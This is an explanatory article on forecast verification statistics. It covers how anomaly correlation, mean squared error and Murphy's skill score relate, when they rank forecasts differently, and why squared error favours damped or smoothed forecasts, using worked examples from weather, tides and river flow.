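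Averaging the correlations of single maps gives every map the same weight, while pooling all dates into one correlation gives more weight to dates with large anomalies. Suppose the observed anomalies at three places are −6, 0 and +6 °C on one date, and the forecast is perfect. On another date they are −1, 0 and +1 °C, and the forecast reverses their signs. The two maps have correlations of 1 and −1, which average 0, but the pooled correlation is 0.95. Pooling seems preferable if getting the pattern wrong does little harm when anomalies are small. Averaging is better for finding out how often the forecast had the pattern right.

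### Centred and uncentred forms

Anomaly correlation also has two formulas. With f′ and o′ for the forecast and observed anomalies, the uncentred form is

Σf′o′ / √[Σf′² × Σo′²]

The centred form first subtracts the mean anomaly over the map from each f′ and o′, as in the formula for R. ECMWF, which coordinates such scores for the World Meteorological Organization, prescribes this form. *SEEDS* (2023), a paper on generating ensembles by machine learning, also uses it. *GraphCast*, *One2N* and *WeatherBench 2* use the uncentred form, although *WeatherBench 2* calls it a Pearson correlation, which is normally centred.

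A uniform bias affects the uncentred correlation but not the centred one, as Siegert, Bellprat and colleagues point out in *Detecting Improvements in Forecast Correlation Skill*. In the three-day table, the forecast is 2 °C too warm everywhere on Monday and 2 °C too cold everywhere on Wednesday. The three maps' correlations average 1.00 when centred and 0.81 when uncentred.

The uncentred correlation can also be much higher than the centred one. In a heatwave with observed anomalies of +4, +5 and +6 °C, a forecast of +6, +5 and +4 °C has a centred correlation of −1 and an uncentred correlation of 0.95. Both values are defensible, because the forecast got the heatwave right but the differences within it wrong. In a warming climate, an outdated climatology would also raise the uncentred correlation, because most forecast and observed anomalies would be positive. The two forms probably differ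 less over the whole globe than over one region, because warm and cold anomalies largely cancel globally.

### Why verifiers correlate anomalies

Seasonal changes can account for much of the correlation between raw forecast and observed values. Suppose a forecaster looks up the climatology for each season and tosses a coin to decide whether to add or subtract 2 °C.

| Season | Climatology (°C) | Observed (°C) | Forecast (°C) | Observed anomaly | Forecast anomaly |
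|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 2 | 4 | 4 | +2 | +2 |
| Spring | 9 | 7 | 11 | −2 | +2 |
| Summer | 18 | 20 | 16 | +2 | −2 |
| Autumn | 11 | 9 | 9 | −2 | −2 |

The raw forecasts and observations have a correlation of 0.90, even though the forecaster knew only that summers are warmer than winters. The correlation of the anomalies is exactly 0, because the coin was right twice and wrong twice.

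Anomaly correlation rewards a forecast for reproducing the seasonal cycle unless the climatology being subtracted includes that cycle. In their 2020 benchmark, Rasp and colleagues subtracted a single average for the whole year. A forecast that repeated the average for each calendar week then had an anomaly correlation of 0.65 for geopotential at 500 hPa (a measure of the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up), 0.77 for temperature at about 1.5 km, and 0.85 for temperature near the ground. All three are above 0.6, which forecasters often treat as the minimum for a useful forecast. *WeatherBench 2* subtracts a separate average for each day of the year and time of day, so forecasts no longer score higher for reproducing the seasonal cycle.

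River runoff also varies with the seasons. Legates and McCabe tested a model of monthly runoff in a Colorado river basin over 17 years and found a correlation of 0.91. The model's mean and standard deviation also almost exactly matched the observed values. But the model did not score significantly better than a baseline that used the long-term mean for each month.

The choice of climatology also matters because seasonal forecasting models drift towards their own typical state, which may be too warm in one region and too wet in another. As *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies* (2024) explains, forecasters therefore usually measure the model's anomalies from the model's own past average for that start date and lead time, and the observed anomalies from the observed average. This removes the typical bias at each place before they calculate a correlation. The US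 weather service's procedure in NCEP's *PMSL Anomaly Correlation Verification* also uses the standard deviation for the day to produce standardised anomalies, which gives more weight to regions where pressure varies little.

Even anomalies can keep some of the seasonal cycle. If a year has a colder winter and a hotter summer than usual, subtracting the average cycle leaves a weaker cycle in the anomalies, and a forecast with the same exaggeration will correlate with it. Radok and Brown (1993), in *Anomaly correlation and an alternative*, proposed partial correlation for time series instead. It subtracts the best-fitting multiple of the climatology from each series, whereas ordinary anomalies subtract the climatology unscaled. This seems a cleaner test of day-to-day skill, but it gives no credit for correctly forecasting an unusually strong seasonal cycle.

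### Petterssen's objections to correlating changes

Verifiers in the 1950s had a similar worry about persistence. Today's pressure map resembles yesterday's, so a forecaster who copied yesterday's map would get a high correlation. To avoid this, verifiers usually correlated the predicted change in pressure with the observed change. Petterssen (1957) showed in *A Note on Verification of Prognostic Charts* that this could give absurd results.

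The argument uses a pressure wave that travels without changing shape, plus a little unpredictable noise. Suppose a forecaster predicts the wave's movement perfectly. If the wave moves half a wavelength during the forecast period, highs and lows swap places. These changes are much larger than the noise, so the correlation is close to 1. If the wave moves a whole wavelength, the final map looks like the first one. The only changes left are noise, so the correlation is close to 0. The score therefore depends on how far the wave travels, even though the forecaster predicts its movement perfectly in both cases.

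The method is also too generous when the wave moves only a short way. The difference between a wave at its old and new positions is itself a wave, but one that shifts only half as far as the original. An error in the forecast position therefore counts for only half as much. For a wave of length L that moves a distance D when the forecast was D*, in the same direction and with both distances less than L, the correlation of the changes is

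cos[π(D − D*) / L]

where the correlation of the pressures themselves would be cos[2π(D − D*) / L].

Petterssen considered a wave 60 degrees long that moves 10 degrees in a day. A forecast whose position error is as large as the movement is of little use, but the forecast and observed pressure changes still have a correlation of cos 30° = 0.87. For a wave 30 degrees long that moves 15 degrees, an error as large as the movement gives a correlation of 0. A verifier would therefore need a different pass mark for each wavelength and speed. The correlation of the pressures themselves would be 0.5 in the first case and −1 in the second.

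Petterssen concluded that verifiers should correlate the pressures and deal with persistence separately. The proposed skill score is (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), where R is the correlation between the forecast and observed maps, and R₀ is the correlation between the observed maps at the start and end of the forecast period. In an experiment with 24-hour winter forecasts for the United States, R₀ was about 0.6 at sea level and 0.9 at 500 hPa. A forecast correlation of 0.95 would mean a skill of 0.88 at sea level but only 0.50 at 500 hPa. Petterssen recommended the score for a representative sample rather than for single forecasts, because correctly predicting that nothing will change can take considerable skill.

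The same forecasts and observations can give different correlations depending on whether raw values, anomalies or changes are compared. A published R is hard to interpret unless the author says which of the three it compares.

### Outliers and neighbouring values

Legates and McCabe also objected that correlation is too sensitive to extreme values. In the full ten-day temperature series, day 1 was by far the coldest and had the largest error, 6 °C. Removing it improves the MSE from 10.0 to 7.1 but lowers R from 0.91 to 0.86. Day 1 raises the correlation because its forecast and observation were both far below their means. If the forecast for that day had been 15 °C instead of 5 °C, R for all ten days would have been 0.66.

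Rank correlation reduces this problem by replacing each value with its rank from lowest to highest. Legates and McCabe point out that it discards the size of the differences and still does not detect errors in level and amplitude. If the extreme day was a real cold spell, its influence on R may be welcome. Computing R with and without the most extreme pair shows how much R depends on that pair.

Having many pairs provides less evidence than it would if they were independent, because weather usually changes little over an hour or 30 km. Rasp and colleagues noted that 40 years of hourly data contain about 350,000 samples, but only around 15,000 if a new weather situation arises once a day. Similarly, a global map on a quarter-degree grid has about a million points but far fewer separate weather systems. Copying every pair ten times would leave R the same and add no evidence, and very similar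 neighbours are almost copies. The standard formulas for the uncertainty of a correlation assume independent pairs, so they underestimate that uncertainty.

### The case for correlation

Correlation is a poor measure of accuracy, as the evapotranspiration methods show, because errors in level and amplitude do not affect it. Legates and McCabe concluded that nobody should use it to judge how well a model fits the data. But the same insensitivity makes correlation useful for identifying what kind of error a forecast has.

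In Taylor's Indian rainfall example, three of 28 climate models had similarly high correlations with the observed annual cycle, but the monsoon was far too weak in one and far too strong in another. A fourth model had roughly the right amplitude but a poor correlation, because its monsoon came too early in the year. RMSE alone would show that a model was wrong, but not whether the error was in the monsoon's strength or its timing. Developers may well need to look at different parts of the model for each kind of error.

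Recent work on machine-learning forecasts uses correlation for much the same reason. *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil* (2026) uses anomaly correlation to check the positions of troughs, ridges and pressure systems, which RMSE does not isolate. *Dynamics-Aware Weighting for Deep Learning Forecasts of Chaotic Systems* (2026) adds a spatial correlation to mean absolute error because errors at individual points don't show whether a forecast has kept the shape of the field.

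Correlation also has no units. Li and Stechmann could express rainfall per three hours or per day without changing the result, because the standard deviations in the formula cancel the conversion factor. Correlations for pressure in pascals and temperature in degrees both fall on the same scale from −1 to 1. However, a correlation of 0.8 may not be equally impressive for both, since some quantities are much easier to predict.

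Correlation fully separates errors in timing and shape from other errors only when the bias and the amplitude ratio are the same for every pair. A model that is always 2 °C too warm over land and 2 °C too cold over the sea has a bias that distorts the pattern on a map and usually lowers R. At any one place, the same bias is constant over time and does not affect the correlation. Correlating over time, or measuring the model's anomalies from its own climatology, can therefore show whether a low map correlation comes from errors in the day's weather or from a fixed local bias.

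## How the scores are related and when they rank forecasts differently

Squared error depends on a forecast's bias and amplitude, while correlation does not. An exact formula connects the two scores, and from it we can work out when they will rank forecasts differently.

### Squared error in terms of bias, amplitude and correlation

Write σf and σo for the standard deviations of the forecasts and observations. Each error is the sum of a part that is the same for every pair and a part that varies:

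f − o = (f̄ − ō) + [(f − f̄) − (o − ō)]

The first part is the bias, b. The second part averages to zero, so the product of the two drops out when we square both sides and average over all pairs. Squaring the second part gives the variance of the forecasts plus the variance of the observations, minus twice their covariance (the average product of the two departures from the mean). The covariance equals σfσoR, because R is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Therefore

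MSE = b² + σf² + σo² − 2σfσoR

For the ten daily temperatures, the formula gives 0.64 + 30.20 + 50.76 − 71.60 = 10.0 squared degrees, which matches the direct calculation. It holds for any set of pairs if every term uses the same pairs and weights and the variances are calculated with a divisor of n, not n − 1.

The separate terms are easy to misread. Since σf² has a plus sign, it may seem that forecasters should vary their forecasts as little as possible. J. F. Yates gave roughly that advice for probability forecasts in 1982, but had to add that someone who always gives the same forecast also loses the covariance term. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, avoids the problem by regrouping the terms:

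MSE = b² + (σf − σo)² + 2σfσo(1 − R)

None of these three terms can be negative, so the MSE is zero only if all three are zero. Hebling Vieira proved this for the Brier score, which is the MSE of probability forecasts. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, had already used the same three terms for models of river flow. In the ten-day example, the bias contributes 0.6 to the MSE and the difference in amplitude contributes 2.7. The imperfect correlation, which reflects errors in timing and shape, contributes 6.7, or about two-thirds of the total.

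The last term also contains σf, so a timing error adds less to the mean squared error when the forecast has a small amplitude. This creates the incentive to damp forecasts, which the next section covers.

### Murphy's skill score

Dividing the formula by σo² gives the normalised MSE:

MSE / σo² = 1 + λ² − 2λR + (b/σo)²

Forecasting the observed mean every time has a normalised MSE of 1. The skill score against that baseline is therefore 1 minus the expression above, or 2λR − λ² − (b/σo)². Adding and subtracting R² turns this into the form that Murphy published in 1988:

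skill = R² − (R − λ)² − (b/σo)²

For the ten days, the skill is 0.836 − 0.020 − 0.013 = 0.803.

The first term, R², is the share of the observed variance that the best straight-line fit to the forecasts would account for. It falls when the timing or shape is wrong. The last term penalizes bias, measured in observed standard deviations. A bias of 2 °C lowers the skill score by 1.0 where the temperature has a standard deviation of 2 °C, but by only 0.04 where the standard deviation is 10 °C. Gupta and colleagues considered this a problem for hydrology because, in a river basin with highly variable flow, a model can have a good score and still be badly wrong about the total volume of water.

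Murphy called the middle term conditional bias. A straight line fitted to predict the observation from the forecast has slope R/λ. If λ = R, the slope is 1, and a forecast of 5 °C above the mean is followed on average by a temperature 5 °C above the mean. If λ is larger than R, forecasts of unusual values are on average too far from the mean, and if λ is smaller, they are too close to it. In the ten-day example the slope is 1.19, so forecasts of unusual values were on average too close to the mean.

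Murphy's middle term is zero when λ = R, but the amplitude term in the previous formula, (σf − σo)², is zero when λ = 1. A forecast with R = 0.6 and λ = 1 has exactly the right amplitude but loses 0.16 of skill to conditional bias. Both formulas are correct, but the amplitude term measures how much the variability of the forecasts differs from that of the observations, while Murphy's term measures whether users can expect, on average, the departure from the mean that was forecast.

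Gupta and colleagues give an example from the Pitten River in Austria, where a runoff model had R = 0.86 and λ = 0.90. When the modelled flow was higher by 1 cubic metre per second, the observed flow was higher by 0.96 on average, so there was almost no conditional bias. But when the observed flow was higher by 1, the modelled flow was higher by only 0.77, so the model tended to underestimate floods even though it was reliable for someone reading its output.

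The economists Mincer and Zarnowitz divided squared error into a mean, a slope and a residual component in 1969, before meteorologists had a similar formula. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) treats this as a special case of a more general split and adds inference methods that help show whether a component differs from zero by more than chance.

The World Meteorological Organization's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* asks centres that issue seasonal forecasts to report R, λ and the bias at every grid point, alongside the skill score. One reason it gives is that the separate terms help regional users adjust or weight the forecasts. It prefers scores for raw forecasts over scores for corrected ones.

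### The Taylor diagram

Without the bias, the formula for MSE has the same form as the law of cosines. For a triangle with sides p, q and r, where φ is the angle between p and q, the law is

r² = p² + q² − 2pq cos φ

If two sides of a triangle have lengths σf and σo, the standard deviations of the forecast and the observations, and the cosine of the angle between them is the pattern correlation R, then the length of the third side is the centred RMSE (the RMSE after removing the bias). Taylor used this relationship to show the forecast's standard deviation, the pattern correlation and the centred RMSE with a single point on a diagram.

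The observations are a point on the horizontal axis, at a distance σo from the origin. Each forecast is a point at a distance σf from the origin, and the cosine of its angle from the axis is R. For the ten-day example, the observations are at 7.1 °C on the axis, and the forecast is 5.5 °C from the origin at an angle of 24 degrees. The distance between the two points is the centred RMSE, 3.06 °C.

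The diagram leaves out the bias, but Taylor suggested adding it as a flag of length b, drawn at right angles to the line between the two points. By Pythagoras's theorem, the distance from the observation point to the tip of the flag is the full RMSE, which is 3.16 °C here. Variables with different units can share one diagram if every length is divided by the σo of its variable, which puts the observations at 1.

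On a Taylor diagram, forecasts with the same correlation lie on a ray from the origin, and those with the same centred RMSE lie on a circle around the observation point. A revised model can easily move closer to that point, which lowers its centred RMSE, while also moving to a ray with a lower correlation.

### Six forecasts of the same tide

Suppose the tide in a harbour follows a sinusoid with an amplitude of 1.41 m. Its variance is 1 m², so the MSE and the normalised MSE are the same number.

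| Forecast | b (m) | λ | MSE | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the amplitude | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Shifted up by 1 m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double the amplitude | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 degrees late | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 30 degrees late | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Constant at the mean | 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined |

For the late forecasts, R is the cosine of the delay, so the MSE for a delay of 60 degrees is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. With a tidal period of 12.4 hours, a delay of 60 degrees is about two hours and 30 degrees is about one hour.

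Four of the six forecasts have an MSE of 1 but very different faults. One always predicts a metre more water than there is, which could put a ship aground at low tide. Another has the right heights but is two hours late. The constant forecast gives no information about the tide. The fourth has double the correct amplitude, so halving its departures from the mean would make it perfect. Correlation also fails to separate three of the forecasts, which all have R = 1 although none is correct.

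Correlation and MSE rank the forecast with double the amplitude and the one that is 30 degrees late in opposite orders. The first forecast has the higher correlation (1 against 0.87), but the second has a much lower MSE (0.27 against 1).

### The condition for a reversal

Murphy's formula gives the general condition for such a swap. Let P be the sum of the two penalties for a forecast:

P = (R − λ)² + (b/σo)²

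The normalised MSE is then 1 − R² + P. Take two forecasts of the same observations, both with positive correlations, and suppose forecast 1 has the higher correlation. Forecast 2 has the lower MSE if and only if

P₁ − P₂ > R₁² − R₂²

In other words, the ranking reverses if the better-correlated forecast loses more through conditional bias and bias than it gains through R².

For the tide, the forecast with double the amplitude has a penalty of 1, and the one that is 30 degrees late has a penalty of 0.02. The penalties differ by 0.98, well above the difference in R² of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the ranking reverses. The half-amplitude forecast has a penalty of 0.25, only 0.23 more than the late forecast's, so it just stays ahead on both scores.

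MSE and pattern correlation rank two forecasts in the same order if the forecasts have the same bias and amplitude ratio, because their MSEs can then differ only through R. *On typical range, sensitivity, and normalization of Mean Squared Error* (2011) considers hydrological models whose mean and variability are forced to match the observations, which makes the skill score linear in the correlation. With b = 0 and λ = 1, Murphy's formula reduces to 2R − 1.

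### The best amplitude for a given correlation

Now suppose that the bias is zero and R is fixed and positive, but we can choose the amplitude. The normalised MSE is

1 − R² + (λ − R)²

It is lowest when λ = R, where it equals 1 − R². The Taylor diagram gives the same result. If the observations are at distance 1 from the origin, the point nearest to them on a forecast's ray is the foot of the perpendicular, at distance R from the origin. If R is negative, the best amplitude that doesn't reverse the sign of the departures is zero.

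A forecaster who knew all the statistics in advance could reach this minimum by replacing each forecast f with

ō + (R/λ)(f − f̄)

The ideal linear correction is the straight line that predicts the observation from the forecast. It removes the bias and changes the amplitude ratio from λ to R, but leaves a positive correlation unchanged. In the tide example, it lowers the MSE from 1 to 0 for the double-amplitude forecast, from 0.27 to 0.25 for the forecast 30 degrees late, and from 1 to 0.75 for the forecast 60 degrees late. MSE and correlation now rank the forecasts in the same order. This holds for any set of forecasts that correlate positively with the observations, because each has a normalised MSE of 1 − R² after the correction.

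The correction can enlarge the forecasts' departures from the mean instead of shrinking them. In the ten-day example, λ is 0.77 and R is 0.91, so the correction enlarges the departures by 19%, and the MSE falls from 10.0 to 8.3.

The amplitude that minimises MSE may not be the one a user wants. *Kling-Gupta linear regression* (Tyralis and Papacharalampous, 2026) compares ordinary least squares with a regression that reproduces the variance of the observations. On the data used to fit them, the two methods' predictions have the same mean and the same correlation with the observations, but least squares has the lower MSE. If R is 0.8, the normalised MSE is 0.36 with least squares and 0.40 with matched variance. A hydrologist who wants realistic flood peaks may accept the higher MSE.

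### Potential and actual skill

R² is the skill a forecast would have after ideal linear correction. This is why Murphy and Epstein (1989) said in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* that the square of the anomaly correlation should be interpreted as potential rather than actual skill. They used historical climatology as the baseline, which added a term for the difference between the historical average and the average during the test period.

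They applied the formula to a small sample of forecasts of geopotential height, 1 to 10 days ahead, from the medium-range forecast (MRF) model. After about four days, actual skill was considerably lower than potential skill, mainly because of conditional bias. The model still produced detailed weather features at lead times when it could no longer predict them, which increased its squared error.

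The formula may explain why the gap grew with lead time. If a forecast keeps its full amplitude and has no bias, its potential skill exceeds its actual skill by (1 − R)². With a correlation of 0.95, the difference is less than 0.003. With a correlation of 0.6, potential skill is 0.36 and actual skill is 0.20.

Potential skill is an optimistic estimate, because a real forecaster has to fit the correction to past data. For the daily temperatures, fitting the straight line to days 1 to 5 lowers the MSE for those days from 13.8 to 8.9, but using the same line for days 6 to 10 raises their MSE from 6.2 to 15.4. The forecasts were 2.2 °C too warm on average in the first five days and 0.6 °C too cold in the next five, so the line corrected a warm bias that had disappeared.

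Nobody would normally fit a correction to five days of data, and a longer record makes such failures less likely. Tyralis and Papacharalampous proved that the scores on the fitting data and on new data approach the same limits as both samples grow. But such results depend on the future resembling the past. A new model version or a change in climate could make an old correction wrong, however many years of data it was fitted to.

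Correlation is therefore a good guide to which forecast would be best after correction, provided there is enough stable data to fit the correction. MSE is more relevant for someone who has to use the forecasts as issued.

### What the usual thresholds mean

Forecasters often judge a correlation by whether it exceeds 0.5 or 0.6. For an unbiased forecast with the same amplitude as the observations, the normalised MSE is 2(1 − R), so each correlation corresponds to a definite error:

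| R | Normalised RMSE | Skill against the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.41 | −1 |

At R = 0.5, the forecast is as accurate as repeating the mean. At R = 0, its root mean squared error is √2 times as large as the mean's, which is also the level where the error of persistence settles. Both results follow mathematically from assuming full amplitude and no bias. Without bias, the correlation needed to match the mean is λ/2, so an overactive model with λ = 1.2 needs a correlation of 0.6, while a forecast with λ = 0.6 needs only 0.3. If λ is 1 but the bias is half an observed standard deviation, the required correlation rises to 0.625.

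Small samples also shift the break-even correlation slightly. The *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* puts it at "approximately 0.5" because its baseline is an average that leaves out the year being forecast, which makes the baseline slightly less accurate. With 20 years of data, the document's formula gives about 0.45.

The threshold of 0.6 is only a convention based on forecasters' experience. ECMWF considers a forecast's placement of weather systems such as cyclones no longer useful below 0.6. In its recent forecasts, the anomaly correlation typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9 for the control and around day 10 for the ensemble mean. But their errors differ at 0.6. An unbiased control with full amplitude would have a normalised RMSE of 0.89, whereas an ensemble mean with the best amplitude, λ = 0.6, would have one of 0.80.

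The choice of correlation threshold affects how far ahead forecasts are reported to be useful. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) compares how far AI weather models can predict forwards and backwards in time, measuring both by the lead time at which the anomaly correlation falls to 0.6. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *MJO prediction in a GFDL Coupled Model*, used a threshold of 0.5 for a tropical weather pattern and reported useful forecasts up to 27 days ahead. With a threshold of 0.6, the same forecasts would have had a shorter useful range.

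### Disagreements over climate models

The faults in the tide table also occur in real models, such as the Indian rainfall models that Taylor compared. On the Taylor diagram, the three well-timed models, A, B and C, lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, but B is much too close to it and C is much too far away. Model D, which has an early monsoon, is about the right distance from the origin but at a wider angle. Model A had the lowest RMSE of all 28 models.

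Taylor also compared an old and a revised version of one climate model on ten quantities, using the average for each month from ten-year simulations. The revised version was closer to the observations on most of them. For sea-level pressure, it had a slightly better (lower) RMSE but a slightly worse (lower) correlation. RMSE fell because the amplitude of the model's pressure variations had become more realistic, which outweighed the loss of correlation.

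Taylor's answer was that it depends on whether a user cares more about amplitude or pattern, so no single skill score can suit everyone. To illustrate this, Taylor proposed a score that penalises amplitudes that are too large or too small:

S = 4(1 + R) / [(λ + 1/λ)² (1 + R₀)]

Here R₀ is the highest correlation a model could reach, given that some of the weather is unpredictable. Rainfall model E scored slightly better than model M, although E's correlation was lower. Taylor then raised (1 + R) and (1 + R₀) to the fourth power, which gives correlation more weight, and M scored better. Choosing between the two versions is a judgement about how much correlation should count.

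In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) ran ten machine-learning weather models from 30 starting dates across all four seasons. RMSE and anomaly correlation also ranked these models differently at some lead times. All the models forecast the same weather, so the rankings probably differed because the models differed in amplitude or bias, although how the scores are averaged over dates can also affect close rankings.

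### The Madden-Julian oscillation

The Madden-Julian oscillation is a large area of cloud and heavy rain that moves eastwards around the tropics over one to two months. Forecasters describe it with two index numbers, which they plot as a point on a plane. The point's distance from the origin shows how strong the oscillation is, and its direction from the origin shows which of eight phases the oscillation is in. To score forecasts of the oscillation, verifiers use versions of RMSE and anomaly correlation that combine both numbers.

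Ichikawa and Inatsu (2016), in *Methods to Evaluate Prediction Skill in the Madden-Julian Oscillation Phase Space*, examined the correlation and RMSE of forecasts by the Japan Meteorological Agency. At a lead time of five days, both scores were better for forecasts that started in phases 4 and 5 and worse for those that started in phases 8 and 1. But the correlation depended mostly on distance from the origin of the phase space and was low wherever the oscillation was weak, while the RMSE differed much more from one side of the plane to the other.

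For example, suppose the observed point is at (2, 0) and the forecast is at (2, 0.5). The error is 0.5, and the cosine of the angle between the two directions is 0.97. If the oscillation is weaker, with the observed point at (0.5, 0) and the forecast at (0.5, 0.5), the error is still 0.5 but the cosine is only 0.71, so the correlation is lower.

Ichikawa and Inatsu concluded that the correlation is unsuitable for models that weaken the oscillation in some phases. They recommended RMSE together with the mean error vector, which gives the size and direction of the forecasts' average error. For the Japanese model, the vectors pointed to the left across the whole plane. This drift would be hard to detect from RMSE or correlation.

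Correlation is easier to defend if the user mainly wants to know where the rain will be. When the oscillation is weak, a small error can put its centre over the wrong ocean, and a low correlation reflects that. But the low correlation does not show that the model itself is worse in those cases.

### When the weather itself changes the score

The condition for a reversal assumes that both forecasts are scored against the same observations. Scores from different years are harder to compare because the observed variability also changes.

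From the end of 2009, the anomaly correlation of ECMWF's main forecasts for the northern hemisphere stopped improving for more than three years, even though the centre kept upgrading its model. Thorpe and colleagues (2013), in *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts*, found that the RMSE of the same forecasts had mostly continued to fall. They looked at geopotential height at 500 hPa, six days ahead. The forecasts had nearly the same activity as the atmosphere, so a rearranged version of the full-amplitude formula applied:

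anomaly correlation ≈ 1 − RMSE² / (2 × activity²)

With a typical activity of 94 m and an RMSE of 53 m, the formula gives a correlation of 0.84, close to the actual 0.83. At these values, the correlation rises by one percentage point if the RMSE falls by 1.7 m, or if the activity rises by 2.9 m and the RMSE stays the same.

Activity was unusually high from mid-2009 to mid-2011, which helped to raise the correlation early in the period. Activity then fell sharply, but so did the RMSE, and the effects of these two changes on the correlation largely cancelled. To separate the effects of the weather from those of the upgrades, Thorpe and colleagues also looked at forecasts from an older ECMWF system that stayed unchanged throughout. Its correlation rose and fell too, and the main forecasts kept improving relative to it on both scores. Thorpe and colleagues concluded that the apparent pause in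 progress was probably not real.

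## Why squared error favours damped and smoothed forecasts

A forecast that puts a storm in slightly the wrong place can have a higher squared error than one that predicts no storm at all. Suppose 10 mm of rain falls in one grid cell and none falls elsewhere. A forecast that puts the 10 mm in the next cell is wrong by 10 mm in two cells, so its squared errors add up to 200 mm². A forecast of no rain is wrong by 10 mm in only one cell, so its total is 100 mm².

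| Forecast | Squared errors (mm²) | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in the next cell | 100 + 100 | 200 |
| 10 mm in a cell far away | 100 + 100 | 200 |
| No rain | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 mm in each of four cells, including the right one | 56.25 + 3 × 6.25 | 75 |

Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A misplaced feature that doesn't overlap the real one counts as an error twice, once where the event happened and once where the forecast put it (*A dataset of one-dimensional idealized probabilistic fields*, 2026). The last row follows an example in JWGFVR's *Why, when a model resolution is improved, do the forecasts often verify worse?*, in which a low-resolution model spreads the same total rain over a larger area. Even if all four cells missed the one where the rain fell, the total squared error would be 125, well below 200.

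The first two rows have the same total, although one forecast is much closer than the other. *Quantifying double-penalty effects and mitigating their impact on forecast verification* describes this as a second problem with traditional scores, which hardly respond to how far away a misplaced feature is. Correlation has both problems. On a map of 100 cells, the forecasts in the first two rows each have a correlation of −0.01, while the spread-out forecast has a correlation of 0.49.

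The double penalty can make a better model look worse. Gilleland (2024) recounts how finer-resolution models scored worse than coarser ones, mainly because of the verification methods. A finer grid can represent sharper storms, which are penalised more heavily when misplaced, and has many more cells where the forecast can be wrong. ECMWF's *Verifying high-resolution forecasts* warns that the problem is especially serious when grid cells are about a kilometre wide. ECMWF therefore also uses spatial scores, which give some credit for rain in roughly the right area.

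For a wave, the penalty grows gradually with the position error. As in the tide example, a wave of the right amplitude has a higher MSE than no wave at all once it is more than 60 degrees, or a sixth of a wavelength, out of position. That is about 1,300 km for a planetary wave 8,000 km long, but only 33 km for a feature with a wavelength of 200 km. Garg and colleagues calculate that a 50 km error adds 1,600 times as much squared error for the small feature as for the planetary wave, using an approximation for small errors. The exact calculation gives about 1,300 times. A forecaster minimising squared error would therefore suppress small features much sooner than large ones.

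### Yang's table of normalised error

Reducing a feature's amplitude usually gives a lower squared error than leaving it out. In slides for NCEP/EMC, the modelling centre of the US weather service, Fanglin Yang tabulated the normalised MSE of an unbiased forecast, 1 + λ² − 2λR, for many combinations of amplitude and correlation. This is part of the table:

| λ | R = 0.2 | R = 0.4 | R = 0.6 | R = 0.8 | R = 1.0 |
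|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.96 | 1.48 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

At R = 0.6, a forecast with the correct amplitude has an error of 0.80, while one damped to 60% of that amplitude has an error of 0.64. Damping to 20% of the correct amplitude also gives 0.80. The error in each column is lowest at λ = R, as the previous section showed.

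Yang noted that dividing the MSE by the observed variance doesn't remove this preference, and neither does Murphy's skill score. The slides advise against using RMSE for extended-range and seasonal forecasts, where correlations are low. But Yang's comparison of two versions of the US global model suggests that RMSE can still be useful if correlation and variance are checked too. The finer version had a lower RMSE for tropical wind in the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Its correlation there was also higher, and its winds near the top of the layer varied more than the other version's. Yang therefore considered the improvement credible. If the correlation had stayed the same and the winds had become weaker, the lower RMSE could have come from damping alone.

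### Damping and smoothing

Damping shrinks all of a forecast's departures from the mean by the same factor, which can lower the MSE but leaves the correlation unchanged. Smoothing removes only some features, usually the small ones, and can improve both scores.

Suppose half of the observed variance comes from a broad weather pattern and half from small-scale detail. A forecaster predicts the broad pattern perfectly and adds detail that looks realistic but has no correlation with what happens. With an observed variance of 1, the options compare as follows:

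| Forecast | λ | R | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad pattern and detail | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Both, damped to half amplitude | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Broad pattern only | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Half the variance of the broad pattern only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

In the first forecast, only the broad pattern contributes to the covariance, which is 0.5. Both standard deviations are 1, so R is 0.5. The MSE is 1.0, because the forecast misses the real detail (0.5) and adds false detail (another 0.5). Dropping the false detail leaves the covariance at 0.5 but reduces the forecast's standard deviation to 0.71. R therefore rises to 0.5 / 0.71 = 0.71, and the MSE falls to 0.5.

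The difference between damping and smoothing explains an apparent contradiction in *Forecast verification using Information and Noise*. Bonavita and Geer (2025) write there that anomaly correlation "is unaffected by forecast activity", but they also report that ensemble means have higher anomaly correlations than single forecasts. Damping a forecast doesn't change its anomaly correlation, but ensemble averaging also smooths the forecast, which raises the correlation. A model with a high anomaly correlation may therefore still have gained from smoothing.

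Removing detail from a forecast can also improve its MSE while worsening its correlation. If the forecast detail had a correlation of 0.45 with the real detail instead of none, removing it would still lower the MSE from 0.55 to 0.50, but it would also lower R from 0.73 to 0.71.

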